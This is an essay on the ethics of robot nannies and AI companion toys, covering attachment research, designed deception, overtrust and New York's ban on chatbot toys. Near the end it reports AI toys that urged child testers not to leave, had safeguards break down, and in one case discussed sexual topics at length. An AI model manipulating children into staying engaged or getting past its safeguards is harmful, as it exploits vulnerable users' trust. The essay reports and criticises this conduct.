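A robot nanny with a woman's voice could make it easier to notice that childcare is treated as women's work, and also help keep it that way. Robertson (2016), in *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, compares humanoid robots with the performers of Japan's all-male Kabuki theatre and all-female Takarazuka Revue, and argues that both expose gender as artificial and changeable while restoring the division between male and female. A parent who has to pick the nanny's voice from a menu might wonder for the first time why a woman's seemed the obvious choice, but the child, who never sees the menu, might learn only that women look after children.

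## Attachment, deception and the duties of designers

In the worst outcome that critics of appealing robots describe, a small child bonds with a machine and goes without the human care she needs. Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield warned of this in 2010 in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, which Pearson and Borenstein cite in their article on companions.

### The case against robot nannies

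In child psychology, attachment mainly means the lasting bond between a young child and her main caregiver. The Sharkeys cite research that found this bond tends to be secure if the caregiver notices the child's signals, understands them and responds promptly. Mothers who misread the signals, for example by trying to play with a tired baby or feed one who wants company, more often have insecurely attached children. A secure bond also helps a child learn to understand other people's feelings.

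The Sharkeys first argue that children will bond with robots. In one study they cite, toddlers aged 10 to 24 months met the humanoid robot QRIO at a day care centre over five months, and touched and hugged it more than a teddy bear. In another, children aged 5 to 13 met a robot called Kismet, and when it didn't answer, they explained that it was deaf, shy or asleep. Their view of it didn't seem to change even after researchers showed them how it worked.

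Sharkey and Sharkey also argue that robots can't respond as a caregiver must. A robot might recognise that a child is crying and make a sympathetic face, but a good carer also needs to work out whether she has lost a toy or suffered abuse. They conclude that a child left with a robot she believes she has a relationship with would at best form an insecure attachment to it, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

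The Sharkeys have no direct evidence for this, because it would be unethical to have robots raise children as an experiment. They infer it from children with unresponsive caregivers, from Romanian orphanages, and from baby monkeys that clung to a cloth-covered dummy for comfort and still grew up disturbed. In all these cases the young lacked good care from a parent, so the evidence is fairly relevant to a robot that replaces a parent but has little bearing on one that a well-loved child has as well. The Sharkeys also point out that robot researchers use words like "bonding" more loosely than developmental psychologists do, so the toddlers who hugged QRIO may not have been attached to it in the psychologists' sense.

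The Sharkeys' conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They worry about near-exclusive care by robots, mainly of children up to five. They don't object to robots as toys, and they think occasional care by a robot may do no more harm than a few hours of television. In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010), their response to commentators, they explain that they deliberately chose the extreme case, as an engineer tests a system until it breaks and then works backwards to find where the trouble began. Toy designers most need that second step, and the Sharkeys hoped other researchers would help with it.

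Belpaeme and Morse, whom Pearson and Borenstein also cite, wrote one of the replies, *Time will tell why it is too early to worry* (2010). They argue that caretakers create false beliefs in children as a normal part of childhood, and that societies already delegate childcare to schools and others. According to the Sharkeys, they also expect robots to be much better at social interaction than the monkeys' dummies, and think engineers can make robots that engage children for long periods. The Sharkeys answer that such long engagement is part of the problem, because a robot that can't replace human care may do more damage the longer a child spends with it.

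The comparison with schools doesn't help Belpaeme and Morse much. Teachers are people and can usually tell why a child is crying, so the fact that parents may delegate care to teachers doesn't show that they may delegate it to a machine. The point about false beliefs is stronger. Few people think a parent wrongs a child by telling her about the tooth fairy, so anyone who objects to a robot's pretended feelings has to explain how the two cases differ.

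### Bonding alongside a human caregiver

Pearson and Borenstein take a position between these two in their paper on play, published online in 2011 and in print in 2013. They observe that roboticists already use features such as large eyes to evoke strong emotional responses from children. They think it may be wrong to let a child become dependent on a robot before she can understand what it is and what it can't do, and that it is probably unwise to let a robot be the only caregiver that feeds and holds an infant. But they suggest that bonding with a main human caregiver at the same time might reduce some of the harm.

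On this view, a robot's large eyes could be harmless in one home and harmful in another. That is awkward for a designer, who sells to both homes and can't check whether a buyer's child has an attentive parent. The children who get the least attention from adults may well spend the most time with the robot.

Pearson and Borenstein think a robot might do some good for exactly these children. They mention a 17-year-old, interviewed by the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who preferred a robot's undivided attention to that of a father always busy with a wireless device. They don't think a robot can replace a parent, but they argue that a distracted parent may change too late to help the child. The Sharkeys accept that a robot would be better than nothing in a terrible orphanage, but fear that people will use the same argument in places that need more staff instead.

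Suppose a company sells a plush owl with very large eyes. A four-year-old girl leaves it on a shelf overnight, and when she picks it up in the morning, it says, "I missed you." If she has attentive parents, the Sharkeys' argument about attachment gives little reason to worry. It gives much more reason if the owl is the main company of a one-year-old whose father works in the next room all day, but what the owl says is false in both homes.

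### Actors, television and the owl

Pearson and Borenstein hold that whether deception is permissible can depend on context. They point out that we accept it from actors and novelists, and from acquaintances who say they are fine when we ask in passing.

The comparison with actors fits the owl poorly. People at a theatre know that they are watching a performance, and it ends when they go home. The Sharkeys note that a child left alone with a puppet soon discovers the illusion, whereas a robot keeps moving and responding when no adult is there. The acquaintance is a better comparison, because the listener may believe the answer. We excuse that lie mainly because it does the listener almost no harm. The owl's remark may also be harmless if the girl smiles and starts to play, but it does more harm if she stays home from a friend's house because she thinks the owl will be lonely.

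Pearson and Borenstein also ask how far any deception comes from the robot, and how far from the children themselves or other people. A child with an ordinary teddy bear decides for herself that it missed her, and usually knows that she is pretending. Pearson and Borenstein suggest that robots might likewise give children more room for imagination. This seems more plausible for a toy whose feelings the child invents than for the owl, whose line the company has already written.

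Children may think that robots have feelings of a different kind from their own. At MIT, the designers of Tega, a fluffy blue robot that plays language games with young children, asked children to place it on a scale from a table to a human adult. The children often put it between a computer and a cat. One child proposed cheering up a sad robot with "robot ice cream". The girl might think of the owl in this way and still give up an afternoon with a friend to spare its feelings.

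The Sharkeys consider the illusion a harmful deceit when someone uses it to lure a child into a false relationship, or when it leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do. This helps distinguish affection from exploitation. A robot owl that greets a child warmly in the morning may do her no harm. But if, each time she tries to put it down, it says it will miss her because the company earns more when she plays for longer, the company is exploiting her kindness, even if the owl's eyes are small.

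Pearson and Borenstein also write that a child who prefers a robot to her parents isn't necessarily more worrying than one who prefers television or video games. They think the main problem in each case is a lack of moderation, and that robots may be less damaging than television because they are interactive. But they acknowledge that robots might worsen an existing social problem by giving people more ways to withdraw from each other.

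The Sharkeys see a robot's interactivity as a danger. Children get restless in front of a screen, so a parent has to keep looking in, but a robot could entertain a child and keep her safe for much longer. Zoll and Spielhagen, two of the commentators the Sharkeys respond to, go further, arguing that an interactive robot inevitably encourages a relationship and that even part-time care by one might affect how a child attaches to people. The Sharkeys think this is worth investigating.

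Both sides therefore expect robots to involve children more than television does, but they disagree about whether that is good for children. The comparison with television is a reasonable argument for limiting a child's hours with the owl. It is less reassuring about what the owl says, because a television doesn't tell a child that it missed her. Teaching her moderation is also harder when the product encourages her to spend more time with it.

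### What designers should do

The paper on play advises designers, among other things, to avoid morally problematic deception or manipulation of children. The owl's maker could easily follow this advice by having the owl say "Hello again", which is friendly and claims no feelings. The owl could probably keep its large eyes.

Pearson and Borenstein also want a human caregiver to stay nearby, partly because someone needs to notice when a robot upsets a child. They cite a child in Turkle's research who thought a robot was refusing to talk to her because it didn't like her, when it was malfunctioning. The girl with the owl might react the same way if its battery ran out and it stopped greeting her, and a parent could explain what had happened.

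A robot also shouldn't do too much for a child. If a child with a physical impairment can't quite reach a ball, a robot that always fetches it may prevent her from finding her own way to get it. Pearson and Borenstein cite a study in which children became too passive when a robot did too much, and they suggest that users might switch the robot between more and less active modes. They note that some frustration is a normal part of growing up, though too much would spoil the game.

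Pearson and Borenstein's advice that a robot should respond harmlessly to mistreatment can conflict with their advice on deception. If the girl throws the owl at a wall and it cries out as if in pain, the cry may teach her not to hurt others, but only by simulating a feeling the owl doesn't have. One could defend the cry because it is for her benefit, but it would be simpler to have the owl go quiet for five minutes, which teaches much the same lesson without the pretence.

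In their later chapter on robots for sick children, Borenstein and colleagues are more concerned with overtrust, which they define as accepting a risk because one believes a robot can do something it can't, or accepting too much risk because one expects the robot to reduce it. Both parents and children can overtrust a robot. A parent might let a robot therapy coach continue a session despite the child's distress, trusting the robot over their own judgement. A robot's manner can also contribute to overtrust. In one experiment, people who had seen a robot make mistakes trusted it again after it apologised or made promises, even though these were only messages on a computer screen. If a few words can restore an adult's trust in a robot that has failed, an owl that says "I missed you" might well persuade a tired parent that it is good company for a toddler.

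Borenstein and colleagues consider remedies including warning lights, robots that work only when the main caregiver is nearby, and robots that refuse certain tasks. A robot might also fail on purpose now and then to keep its user alert. They point out that this could be dangerous, for example if a child in a robotic exoskeleton is halfway up a ladder. Deliberate failure wouldn't suit the owl either, since a child may think a silent toy is unfriendly. An owl that worked only near a parent would avoid most of what the Sharkeys fear, but many parents would buy the owl so that they could leave the room. Borenstein and colleagues accept that constant supervision at home is impractical.

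Joanna Bryson, another of the commentators on the Sharkeys, puts more of the responsibility on parents. In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson argues that legal liability should rest with the parent or other responsible adult, and that roboticists' main duty is to educate parents and study how robots affect children. Manufacturers, however, may prefer parents not to be too well informed. The Sharkeys credit Bryson with suggesting that companies will make robots attractive, perhaps label them as entertainment only, and leave parents to discover that the robots can serve as babysitters.

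The law on neglect may not protect the child in that case. The Sharkeys describe a British couple who received two-year prison sentences for leaving their 16-month-old home alone for up to three hours at a time while they worked. If a robot had kept the child physically safe and let the parents watch from nearby, neglect would have been harder to prove. Emotional harm is even harder to trace to a robot.

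Tega's designers propose letting parents, teachers and children share in design decisions, rather than just asking for their opinions. They compare a parent who hides vegetables in a child's dinner with a food company that does so without telling anyone. The child may benefit either way, but they think the company shouldn't decide alone whether to deceive her. On this view, the owl's maker should at least have asked parents whether they wanted a toy that says it misses their children.

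Parents can be wrong, however, and the designers accept that some relationships are bad for a child whatever her parents think. The Sharkeys quote online reviews of a Hello Kitty robot, though they couldn't authenticate them. In one, a parent is delighted that a little boy "hardly even talks to me at all". A design panel of such parents would probably approve the owl and ask for it to talk more. Shared decisions are a good safeguard against a company's interests, but a child also needs some protection when her parents put their own convenience first.

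### Toys that hold conversations

The Sharkeys predicted in 2010 that care robots might hold superficially convincing conversations with young children within five to ten years. Toys with AI chatbots now do this, and some resemble the owl. The U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, found that two of the toys it tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). It also found that safeguards varied and at times broke down entirely, and that one toy discussed sexual topics at length. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers tests of three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and rates the overall risk of AI toys as "unacceptable", partly because of attachment. Klein (2026) reports in *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* that the organisation advises parents of children under five to avoid such toys.

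In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bans making, distributing and selling toys with built-in AI chatbots for five years from 22 February 2027. Penalties run to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to the official release cited in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). A separate law from October requires companies to block harmful chatbot features for users under 18. These include pretending to be a friend, according to Yanes's *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026). Bryson had feared that rare cases of neglect or misuse would lead to bans on robots. Hochul instead objected to what the toys themselves were "saying" (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026).

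Looks are a smaller part of the problem with these toys. GeekRadar's *New York's chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) explains that the ban depends on whom a toy is for and what kind of relationship its software is meant to sustain, so a bear that only plays a recorded story is treated differently from one that converses. The owl, with its huge eyes and one recorded sentence, would probably stay on sale, while a plain-faced doll that chats could not. Chatbots also complicate the argument that designers are responsible for a robot's appeal because they choose its features, since the company may not have written the words a toy uses to beg a child to stay. But the company chose to put a system it couldn't fully control into a toy for small children, and that seems at least as hard to excuse as writing those words.
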